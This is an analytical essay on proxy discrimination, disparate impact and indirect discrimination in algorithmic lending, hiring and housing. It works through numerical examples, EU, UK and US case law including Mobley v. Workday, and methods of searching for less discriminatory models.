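Many computer scientists, including Ceccon and colleagues, use "proxy" for any input that correlates with a protected trait. This definition is easy to apply but covers too much. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a review of competing definitions, gives the example of a genetic test that predicts sickle cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but it predicts the disease because of the gene, so it seems odd to call it a proxy for race. A correlation also depends on the population, and might be absent in the state of Georgia as a whole but strong in Atlanta.

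Stricter definitions also have problems. One requires the trait and the proxy to predict each other. A gym's locker rooms would then be proxies for sex, but an individual locker would not, because a person's sex doesn't reveal which locker they use. Another requires the trait to cause the proxy. Tschantz objects that an employer could avoid workers with high health costs by asking who is willing to gather shopping trolleys. This definition would not count that willingness as a proxy, because good health causes both the willingness and the low health costs.

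Tschantz finds no clearly correct definition of proxy discrimination. The case for using the term is stronger if an input accurately predicts the protected trait, the model relies on that input, the decisions differ between groups, and the input's link with the trait explains why the model uses it.

### How a model rebuilds a missing trait

Some inputs, such as first names, reveal a trait almost by themselves, while others reveal it only in combination. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B shop at a certain supermarket. A guess at a person's group based on this fact alone will be right 60% of the time. With 25 independent facts of the same strength, a guess that follows the majority of them is right 85% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98% of the time. Real signals overlap, so a model would need more of them for the same accuracy, but browsing or spending records can supply thousands.

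If group B has a higher recorded default rate, training gives a little weight to each signal that is more common in group B, and the weights add up. The model does not have to identify anyone's group as a separate step. Prince and Schwarcz therefore expect that removing the obvious proxies will lead models to rely on less obvious ones, such as television viewing habits.

A small example shows how little can change when a lender deletes the protected trait, here group membership, from its data. The lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 95% live in the north of the city and 80% have high incomes. In group B, 95% live in the south and 60% have high incomes. Within each group, income doesn't depend on district, and neither does the default rate at a given income. The recorded default rates are 4% for high earners and 8% for low earners in group A, and 8% and 16% in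 group B. The lender approves anyone whose estimated risk of default is at most 10%.

If the model knows each applicant's group, it refuses only the low earners in group B. Without that input, it estimates the risk for each combination of postcode and income. The low earners in the south consist of 10 people from group A and 380 from group B, so their estimated risk is

(10 × 8% + 380 × 16%)/390 = 15.8%.

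The estimate is 8.8% for low earners in the north, of whom 190 are from group A and 20 are from group B. The model rejects the low earners in the south and approves everyone else.

| Inputs | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, postcode, income | 100% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Postcode, income | 99% | 62% | 0.63 |
| Income | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |

Deleting group membership from the data changes the decision for only 30 of the 2,000 applicants. Deleting the postcode as well raises the impact ratio to 0.75, but it doesn't help anyone in group B. The lender now refuses every low earner, including 190 more people from group A whose actual risk is only 8%.

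Postcode fits Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy because it doesn't help predict default once the lender knows an applicant's group and income. Income also correlates with group, but low earners default twice as often as high earners within each group, so income helps predict default even when the group is known.

### Predicting the trait from the inputs

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, propose testing for this problem by training a second model to predict the protected trait from the other inputs. They measure its success by the balanced error rate, the average of the two groups' error rates. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. In the example, postcode alone predicts group with a balanced error rate of 5%. Income alone gives (20% + 60%)/2, or 40%, if the second model assigns high earners to group A and low earners to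 group B.

Feldman and colleagues connect this measure with the four-fifths rule. Suppose a lender approves a share β of group B, and the impact ratio is 0.8 or lower. It must then approve at least 1.25β of group A. An observer could guess that everyone approved belongs to group A and everyone refused to group B. The guess is wrong for β of group B and for at most 1 − 1.25β of group A, so the balanced error rate is at most

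(β + 1 − 1.25β)/2 = ½ − β/8.

If even the best possible predictor has an error rate above this threshold, no model that uses those inputs and approves a share β of group B can have an impact ratio of 0.8 or lower. For β = 60%, the threshold is 42.5%. A predictor that uses income alone has an error rate of 40%, so the lender cannot rule out a disparity, and the actual impact ratio is 0.75. In experiments on three datasets, Feldman and colleagues found no case in which data passed the test but a model still had an impact ratio far below 0.8.

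The test is weak when a firm selects very few people. If a lender approves 3% of group A and 2% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.67, but guessing people's groups from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.5%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a model with any level of disparity can have a balanced error rate arbitrarily close to 50%. An auditor also cannot be sure of having found the best predictor. Even if the inputs reveal the trait, this shows only that a model could use them to produce a disparity, so the auditor still has to find out whether the lender's model does.

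### Proxy capacity and proxy use

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use in a two-part test for direct discrimination in EU law. Proxy capacity means that an input, or a combination of inputs, has an "inextricable link" with a protected trait. Proxy use means that the model uses that input or combination in a way that leaves the claimant worse off. A photograph usually reveals skin colour, but a program can analyse photographs without using skin colour to disadvantage anyone.

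The simplest measures of capacity are correlation and mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Both can miss a link that holds for only some values. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* illustrates this with American census data on 48,842 people. The mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.27, on a scale where 1 means the variables are interchangeable. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were male, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were female. The score is low because other categories, such as "own child", reveal little about sex.

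Counting people in each category reveals such links but can also produce false ones. All 23 people from Laos in the data were Asian or Pacific Islander, but that is a small sample. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, suggests judging an input by its most revealing range of values. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, also warns against using the same cut-off for every group. Suppose a lender calls an input a proxy if at least 95% of the people with some value belong to one group. For a group that makes up half the population, that value must multiply the odds of membership by 19. For a group that makes up 3%, it must multiply them by 614. Sharma would require the same multiplier *B* for every group, which gives the cut-off

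*T* = *B*π/(1 − π + *B*π),

where π is the group's share of the population. With *B* = 19, the cut-off for the smaller group falls to 37%. The firm still has to choose *B*, and if it divides an input into very small ranges, some will look revealing by chance.

Each of these measures applies to one input at a time. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attendance at the school nor age reveals a graduate's sex, but together they can. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* recommends looking for such combinations by predicting the trait from several inputs, much as Feldman and colleagues do, with the same type of model as the one in use. A search through many combinations and subgroups will also find some that seem to reveal the trait only by chance.

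To measure proxy use, an investigator changes the proxy and checks whether the decision changes. In the lending example, giving a low earner from the south a northern postcode turns a refusal into an approval. The method also works for a word such as "women's" on a CV. It is much harder to apply when the proxy is spread across many inputs, as with skin colour in photographs, because the investigator would need photographs that differ in skin colour and nothing else.

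Changing only one input to a model, such as a person's recorded sex, can miss that input's indirect effects. For example, a hiring model might give almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to programming experience, which many applicants gained by studying computer science.

### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

For a proxy to count as direct discrimination, British courts require an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the trait. In *James v Eastleigh*, offering free swimming to people of pension age was direct discrimination because it disadvantaged men aged 60 to 64 and no women. Sex was built into the state pension age, much as descent was built into the admissions test in the *JFS* case. In the lending example, ten of the 390 applicants whom the model refuses are not in group B, so postcode would narrowly fail the British test.

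The EU's Court of Justice is less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs is not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also affect someone who wears a large political badge. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* concludes that the courts look for a deterministic link, meaning that the person would not have met the criterion but for the trait, though it acknowledges that no court has stated this explicitly. Most proxies that a model learns are only probabilistic, so they would not meet this standard.

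Using a less exact proxy can still be direct discrimination if someone chose it because of the trait. The main authority is the CJEU's ruling in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company had put the district's meters on pylons six to seven metres above the ground, too high for her to read hers. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres. The company blamed tampering and illegal connections, but withdrew its requests for an expert report and witnesses, saying the problem was common knowledge. Both sides accepted that it used the high meters only in Roma districts.

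The court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it because most residents were Roma, as Nikolova's lawyer explains in a post on EU Law Analysis (2015). If it had another reason, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to justify it. The company wanted to compare the district only with others that had similar levels of tampering, but the court refused.

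In its press summary, the European Court of Justice (2015) wrote that the practice "seems to be disproportionate" even if the company could prove tampering. Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, an account from the claimant's side, calls the practice unjustifiable. It reports that the company agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court ruled, so that court did not have to choose between direct and indirect discrimination. McCrudden, in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, asks whether the European ruling changed the boundary between the two.

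It is unclear how *CHEZ* applies to a model that finds a proxy by itself. In the lending example, nobody chose postcode because of ethnicity. But if the two groups are ethnic groups, postcode is useful to the model only because it reveals ethnicity. A claimant could argue that ethnicity is therefore the real ground for the refusal. A court that looks for a human reason might instead treat the case as indirect discrimination.

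American law depends more on intent. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), an employer fired a man whose pension rights were about to vest. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service are distinct from age, even though the two are correlated. The result would be different if the employer had targeted workers with that pension status because it assumed they were older. Prince and Schwarcz therefore classify deliberate use of a proxy as disparate treatment and unintentional use as disparate impact. They add that disparate impact claims are generally unavailable under state insurance law.

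### Traits that affect the outcome

Proxies are hardest to avoid when the protected trait really does help to predict the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons why it might:

- The trait causes the outcome. Almost everyone with the gene for Huntington's disease develops it. An insurer that may not use genetic tests could learn much the same from family history or visits to a support group's website.
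- The trait stands in for something hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, but insurers cannot easily observe care.
- The trait stands in for something that the firm could measure but hasn't. If a job requires tall workers and the employer doesn't know applicants' heights, a model might use viewing habits to infer sex, and sex to infer height.

A trait can predict an outcome for several reasons at once. Women live longer than men partly because of biology, partly because of differences in habits such as smoking, which an insurer could ask about, and perhaps partly because of social roles that are hard to measure.

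Better data can reduce the use of proxies in some of these cases. A device that records sudden braking measures careful driving more directly than sex does, and the employer could ask for applicants' heights (though a height requirement may itself be indirect discrimination). But more data will not help when the trait causes the outcome.

Suppose people with a certain disability cost a health insurer $9,000 a year and everyone else costs $3,000. Any accurate model will predict higher costs for the disabled group, whatever inputs it uses, so the prediction becomes a proxy for disability. The insurer can avoid this only by predicting less accurately or by not basing premiums on the prediction. American health insurance law mostly keeps such predictions out of premiums. The Affordable Care Act lets insurers vary premiums only by age, smoking, area and whether a plan covers a family. The federal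 ban on genetic discrimination covers health insurers and employers, but not life insurers, for whom the rules vary by state.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that laws against using predictive traits are meant to protect people from particular outcomes, so a proxy that produces the same outcome defeats their purpose. For example, a proxy might make it harder for a woman who reports domestic abuse to buy life insurance. Tschantz cites two legal scholars, Alexander and Cole, who are less sure that unintentional proxy use is wrong. They think open discrimination does harm partly by reinforcing negative attitudes, which a hidden proxy does not do. Even if they are right, a hidden proxy can still prevent someone from getting insurance.

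### If almost every useful input is a proxy

Income, education and credit history all correlate with protected traits, and the gaps in employment history at issue in the claim against Workday may as well. Tschantz warns that any attempt to define and eliminate proxy discrimination must either use an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

Removing every trace of a trait can also make a model less accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) repeats a warning by Barocas and Selbst that withholding proxies often removes information relevant to the decision. The loss varies widely. When Feldman and colleagues altered German credit data so that the inputs no longer revealed whether someone was young or old, the model's balanced accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Removing traces of sex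 from American income data reduced balanced accuracy only from about 74% to 72%.

One reply is that correlation should only be a reason to investigate further. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the lender could keep income because it predicts default within each group. To apply their definition, an analyst can add the protected trait to the model and see whether the weight on the suspected proxy falls. This requires data on the trait, which lenders often have to estimate from names and addresses. The test can also mislead. For example, if two inputs carry identical information, some methods give each half the weight, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

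Another reply is to cap how much proxy power an input may have. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop these caps gradually. Someone would have to choose the numbers, and research that Sharma cites found that regulators had given lenders no concrete metrics. Sharma proposes using inputs that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, as reference points. This would be practical, but it assumes that the accepted inputs are fair.

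Grimmelmann and Westreich would shift the burden of explanation to an employer whose model has a disparate impact. The employer would have to explain why the model's inputs predict good work other than by revealing race. If it could not, a court would assume that the model was in effect using race. Tschantz discusses this argument, as do Prince and Schwarcz. Under a similar rule for credit, the lender in the example could defend its use of income but not its use of postcode.

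## Disparate impact and indirect discrimination

A claimant can challenge a model's effects as disparate impact in the United States or indirect discrimination in Europe, even if nobody chose the model's inputs because of race.

### The American claim

The American category of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had confined Black workers at a North Carolina plant to its lowest-paid department. From the day Title VII took effect in 1965, new employees needed a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests to work in any other department. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court did not find any intent to discriminate, but it ruled against the company because the company hadn't shown that either requirement was related to doing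 the job well. Employees without diplomas, hired under older rules, were performing satisfactorily.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has up to four steps:

1. The claimant identifies a particular employment practice.
2. She shows that it causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
3. The employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
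4. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

A successful claimant can obtain back pay and a court order, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination.

Other statutes also allow disparate impact claims. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The claimant had argued that Texas awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas and too few in white ones. The Court required "robust causality", meaning that a claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused a statistical gap, not only that the gap exists. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed it because the claimant had not identified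 a specific policy that produced the gap.

In disparate impact cases about age, an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. The Justice Department now disputes that parts of the disparate impact doctrine are constitutional, but private claimants still rely on it.

### The European and British claim

The European and British test has similar steps, but it puts more of the burden of proof on the defendant.

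| Step | Title VII | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A particular employment practice | A provision, criterion or practice |
| Effect | A disparity the practice causes, usually shown by statistics | A particular disadvantage, shown with or without statistics |
| Justification | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |
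| Alternative | The claimant must identify one | The defendant must show that the measure is necessary |

A British claimant does not have to explain why a practice disadvantages her group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test before they could be promoted. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to find the reason, but had to show that the test disadvantaged their group and that they had suffered this disadvantage themselves. The employer could answer that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing.

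An applicant can rarely work out how a machine learning model reached its score. Under *Essop*, she could still rely on the pattern of results and leave the employer to justify the model.

### The whole model or one input

The choice between challenging the whole model, one of its inputs or the cut-off score affects whether a claimant can prove causation.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Its inputs include the applicant's postcode and nearest bank branch, which reveal much the same information about ethnicity. If the lender removes the postcode and retrains the model, the model relies more on the branch and the gap stays at 20 percentage points. Removing only the branch doesn't change the gap either. Removing both reduces the gap to 8 points. An expert who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither causes any disparity, although together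 they account for 12 points.

Challenging the whole model avoids this problem. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a supplier of recruitment software, the claimant challenged the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this broad description of the practice in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Workday objected that the tools varied between employers, but the judge found it plausible that they shared a discriminatory component.

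A broad description also puts the claimant at a disadvantage. If she challenges the whole model, the lender can defend it by its overall accuracy, even if one input adds little to that accuracy and a lot to the gap. The lender has to justify using that input if she challenges it alone.

An employer cannot defend a discriminatory screening stage by correcting the overall results later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 22.9% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the test to challenge it. The same rule would apply to an employer whose recruiters compensate for a biased model.

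### The comparison pool

The size of a disparity depends on whom the court compares. British tribunals normally include everyone the practice applies to, so for a screening model the pool would be every applicant it scored. American courts often limit the comparison to people with the basic qualifications for the job. That limit is reasonable if the job requires a nursing licence, but if the employer defines "qualified" by the model's own score, the comparison will hide any bias in that score.

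The full list of applicants is sometimes too narrow to show a requirement's disparate impact. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The Supreme Court accepted national figures showing that these minimums would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. It did not insist on figures for actual applicants, because people who knew they were too small might not have applied.

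Online advertising can distort the applicant pool in a similar way. Suppose a city has 10,000 men and 10,000 women suited to a job, and a platform shows the advertisement to 8,000 of the men and 2,000 of the women. If 5% of those who see it apply, the employer receives 400 applications from men and 100 from women. If a hiring model then selects half of each group for interview, its impact ratio is 1. But 2% of the suitable men and 0.5% of the suitable women reach an interview, a ratio of 0.25. This disparity comes from the advertising, so a claimant would challenge that practice rather than the hiring model.

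### Whether accuracy is a justification

Barocas and Selbst argue that American courts would often accept a model's predictive accuracy as a defence. If an employer chooses a target variable that matters for the job, such as sales, and the model predicts it reasonably accurately, the employer can say that the model is job-related. Most models that an employer would want to use could pass this test, so the main remaining question is whether the target variable matters enough to the job. The claimant can still look for a less discriminatory alternative, but she would usually need the employer's data to find one. Barocas and Selbst regard this as a weakness of the law.

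Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, objects that it is circular to defend a model on the ground that its inputs correlate with job performance. A program that searches thousands of inputs for such correlations will almost always find some, so an employer could justify nearly any model this way. Kim would require the employer to show that no fault in the data or in the model's construction biases the results.

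The accuracy defence is weakest when the label is biased. The hiring model described earlier copied managers' scores and recommended 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Suppose the applicants who can do the job well are those 80 and another 20 of the women. The model is then 100% accurate against the scores but 90% accurate against ability, and all 20 of its errors are rejections of capable women.

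American law already addresses bias in the measures used to validate employment tests. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests with a study meant to show that the results matched supervisors' rankings of its workers. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because the supervisors' standard was so vague that nobody could tell what they were judging. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, employers should also check measures of job performance for factors that would unfairly alter a group's scores.

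Barocas and Selbst's worry seems justified when a model accurately predicts something that matters for the job, but less so when the label is a doubtful measure of it. Even then, the claimant must still give the court a reason to distrust the label. The researchers in the American hospital study had diagnoses and laboratory results, but an applicant rejected in a one-line email has no comparable evidence.

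European law gives accuracy less weight. Suppose an employer's model rejects applicants who took long career breaks. This raises the share of new employees who stay for two years from 70% to 72%, but lowers the selection rate for women from 50% to 35%. Career breaks help predict who will stay, so an American employer might argue that the model is job-related. A European court would also ask whether the employer needs such a rule and whether a gain of 2 percentage points is worth the harm to women. In *CHEZ*, even proven tampering seemed too weak a justification for the high electricity meters, so an accurate prediction of tampering would hardly be enough.

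### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test of these rules. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it.

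In July 2024 Judge Lin let the disparate impact claims against Workday proceed. Workday had argued that federal employment law applies to employers and that it only supplied software. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. It makes no difference, she held, whether a person or a program carries out that function. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

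Lin described what could happen without this rule. A supplier could deliberately design a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and not tell the employers who use it. The employers would lack the intent needed for disparate treatment, and the supplier would fall outside the statutes. But she dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because, even if Workday knew about a discriminatory effect, that would not prove it intended one.

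As evidence of a disparity, Lin compared Mobley's record to that of 100 similar, qualified applicants whom a single employer had rejected. The comparison was enough for the case to continue, but it would be weak statistical evidence at trial. All of Mobley's applications described the same career, so one unattractive feature of his CV could explain many of the rejections.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim through a collective action, which people must opt in to. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. Workday's customers used its recommendations in different ways, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) reasoned that everyone shared the central question of whether the recommendation system had a disparate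 impact on applicants over 40.

Workday then argued that the age statute protects only existing employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held this, but Lin rejected the argument in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

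Her order of 22 June 2026 allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the claimants alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Applicants in other states might therefore be able to use California law.

The same order let one claimant, a cancer survivor with asthma, continue with a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave. Lin had dismissed an earlier version because it contained no facts about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. In June she decided only that the new allegations were within the changes she had permitted; she did not decide whether the software uses such proxies. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the claimants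 had added it without permission. Workday told Reuters that the allegations were false and that its technology considers only job qualifications (republished in Claims Journal as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

The claimants have had trouble getting the data they need to prove a disparity. In May 2026 another judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to order Workday to hand over the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday did not control its customers' data on applicants. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) adds that some of those customers had told the claimants to get the data from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce documents about its own workforce, because it uses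 the same tools to hire.

On 14 September 2026 the claimants asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. The claimants' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

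Applicants' descriptions of rejection or silence reveal little about whether the feature causes discrimination. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites evidence that Workday's recruitment software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applicants would report these outcomes whether or not the software discriminated. A useful test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the feature.

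Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not yet certified a class, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### The SafeRent and Earnest settlements

SafeRent sells landlords a score that rates prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, was turned down for an apartment after SafeRent gave her a low score, although her references showed she had paid rent on time for years. She and others sued in 2022. They alleged that the score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored vouchers, through which the government pays much of a tenant's rent.

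Even if credit history predicts missed rent among tenants who pay the full amount themselves, it may be a poor guide for tenants whose rent is paid largely by the government. An accuracy figure for all tenants combined would not show how well it predicts missed rent in the second group.

In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed, even though landlords made the final rental decisions. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in an agreement the court approved in November 2024. The company also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders in certain products for five years unless independent experts validated the scores. It did not admit wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether the score had an unlawful disparate impact.

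The Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. She alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which she said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. This claim targets a single input, and to justify using that input, a lender would have to explain why it should judge a graduate by the defaults of other people from the same college. The attorney general also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models and improve its oversight of them but did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the allegations.

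### Meta's job advertisements

Two European equality bodies have applied the concept of indirect discrimination to a model that decides who sees an advertisement. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without asking the platform to target men or women. Meta's system still showed advertisements for some jobs mostly to women and others mostly to men, in line with gender stereotypes.

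In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Meta had indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached the same conclusion in October and recommended that Meta change its system. Meta disagreed with the French decision. Neither body can impose a fine, and their decisions do not bind Meta as a court judgment would.

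These decisions treat the delivery system as the practice, so the claimants did not need to show that Meta or an advertiser intended to exclude anyone. Meta could argue that it shows people advertisements they are likely to click on, but clicks may reflect the same stereotypes, and women cannot respond to vacancies they are not shown.

### Why European law is hard to automate

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that a company in Europe cannot avoid indirect discrimination by programming a legal threshold into its model. The EU's Court of Justice has not set a fixed threshold for an unlawful disparity. It has used phrases such as "considerably more" and left national courts to decide which groups to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a gap must be.

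*Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The EU court doubted that this gap was large enough by itself to show indirect discrimination, but said that a smaller gap could do so if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords later held that the persistent gap required justification, and found the rule justified. A program that looked only for ratios below 0.8 would not have flagged this gap.

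Wachter and her co-authors point out that European judges often rely on common knowledge, such as the fact that more women than men work part-time. Such knowledge doesn't help when a model groups people by browsing behaviour, because nobody has an intuition about who belongs to those groups. They therefore recommend that companies give courts a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

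At the earlier lender with an impact ratio of 0.67, group B makes up 60% of refusals and 40% of approvals. If approval depends only on income, this difference disappears among people with similar incomes. Calculating both results doesn't settle which comparison is fair, so a court has to decide.

European law differs from American law here only in degree, since American courts do not treat the four-fifths rule as binding either. In both systems, a company can program a warning for impact ratios below 0.8. But in Europe it may have to justify a ratio of 0.89, and it may be able to defend one of 0.7 if its reasons are strong enough.

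## Less discriminatory alternatives and corrections that use protected traits

An American claimant who loses on the question of business necessity can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. A company can look for one before anyone sues, because training and comparing extra models is often cheap.

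### How a lender searches

The lender trains many candidate models, varying the inputs, the training settings or the random starting point. It then measures each model's accuracy and gap in approval rates on records it kept out of training. Five invented models show how the lender might choose.

| Model | Accuracy | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 88.0% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
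| P | 88.1% | 59% | 44% | 15 points |
| Q | 87.6% | 57% | 46% | 11 points |
| R | 87.5% | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| S | 82.0% | 52% | 51% | 1 point |

The lender can discard R, because Q is more accurate and has a smaller gap. It can also discard its current model, because P is better on both measures. It will choose P if it refuses to give up any accuracy, or Q if it accepts a loss of half a point. Model S almost closes the gap but makes 50% more mistakes than the current model.

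A lender that compares many models and picks the one with the smallest measured gap should test that model again on fresh records, because its low measurement is partly due to luck. If 100 models all had a true gap of 20 points, and random error typically shifted each measurement by 2 points, the smallest measured gap would be about 15 points.

### The argument that a better model usually exists

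Equally accurate models can have different gaps in selection rates, so a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to have picked the one with the smallest gap. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model "almost always exists". Companies often say that a fairer model would have to be less accurate, and the paper objects that this assumes a single best model.

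They would therefore require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model, and to prove that they had searched as part of the business necessity defence. Rejected applicants rarely have the data or computing power to search for themselves. Some older employment rulings support such a duty, since they expected the employer to show that an apparent alternative would not work. But no court had considered it for algorithms when the article appeared.

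In one practical example, Upstart let an independent monitor examine its lending model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones, then tried different combinations of inputs and training settings. It treated a model as equally good if its average error fell within the range of uncertainty around the average error of Upstart's model. One alternative significantly reduced the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within a narrow version of that range. Another reduced both gaps further but stayed only within a wider version.

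Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy too much and declined to adopt it. The search had taken almost two years, and Upstart had already replaced the model the monitor was examining. Two of the article's five authors had advised a civil rights group involved in the monitoring, so they were not neutral.

The monitor's test also accepts alternatives more readily when a lender has few test records. The range of uncertainty is then wide, so many models will count as "equally good" even if some are worse.

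Searching for a less discriminatory model cannot fix a bad target variable or tainted records. Black and colleagues say tenant-screening companies that rely on criminal, eviction and credit records should not be able to defend a model by showing they looked for a fairer version.

### Formal limits on the search

A lender can easily construct a model that looks better on past data. For example, a rule could approve everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no gap in approval rates between groups of recent applicants, but no lender could use it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, use this example to show that measured performance alone cannot define an alternative. They would ask whether a court could reasonably expect the model to be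 at least as accurate, with a significantly smaller gap, for people it has not yet assessed.

A lender may choose arbitrarily between two models that looked equally good during development, then learn from later applications that the one it rejected had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think the later data should not be used to blame the lender for its original choice, though the data are a good reason to switch models now.

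A company might also argue that some disparity is unavoidable because the groups have different base rates. This is true only for very accurate models. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as

*U* = *t* − *wf*,

where *t* is the share of all good payers approved, *f* is the share of all non-payers approved and *w* is the weight given to wrongful approvals. If group A has the higher base rate, a rule with no gap can be at least as useful as the company's model whenever the model's *U* is no higher than

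*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*A/*n*₊, *wn*B/*n*₋) × (*p*A − *p*B).

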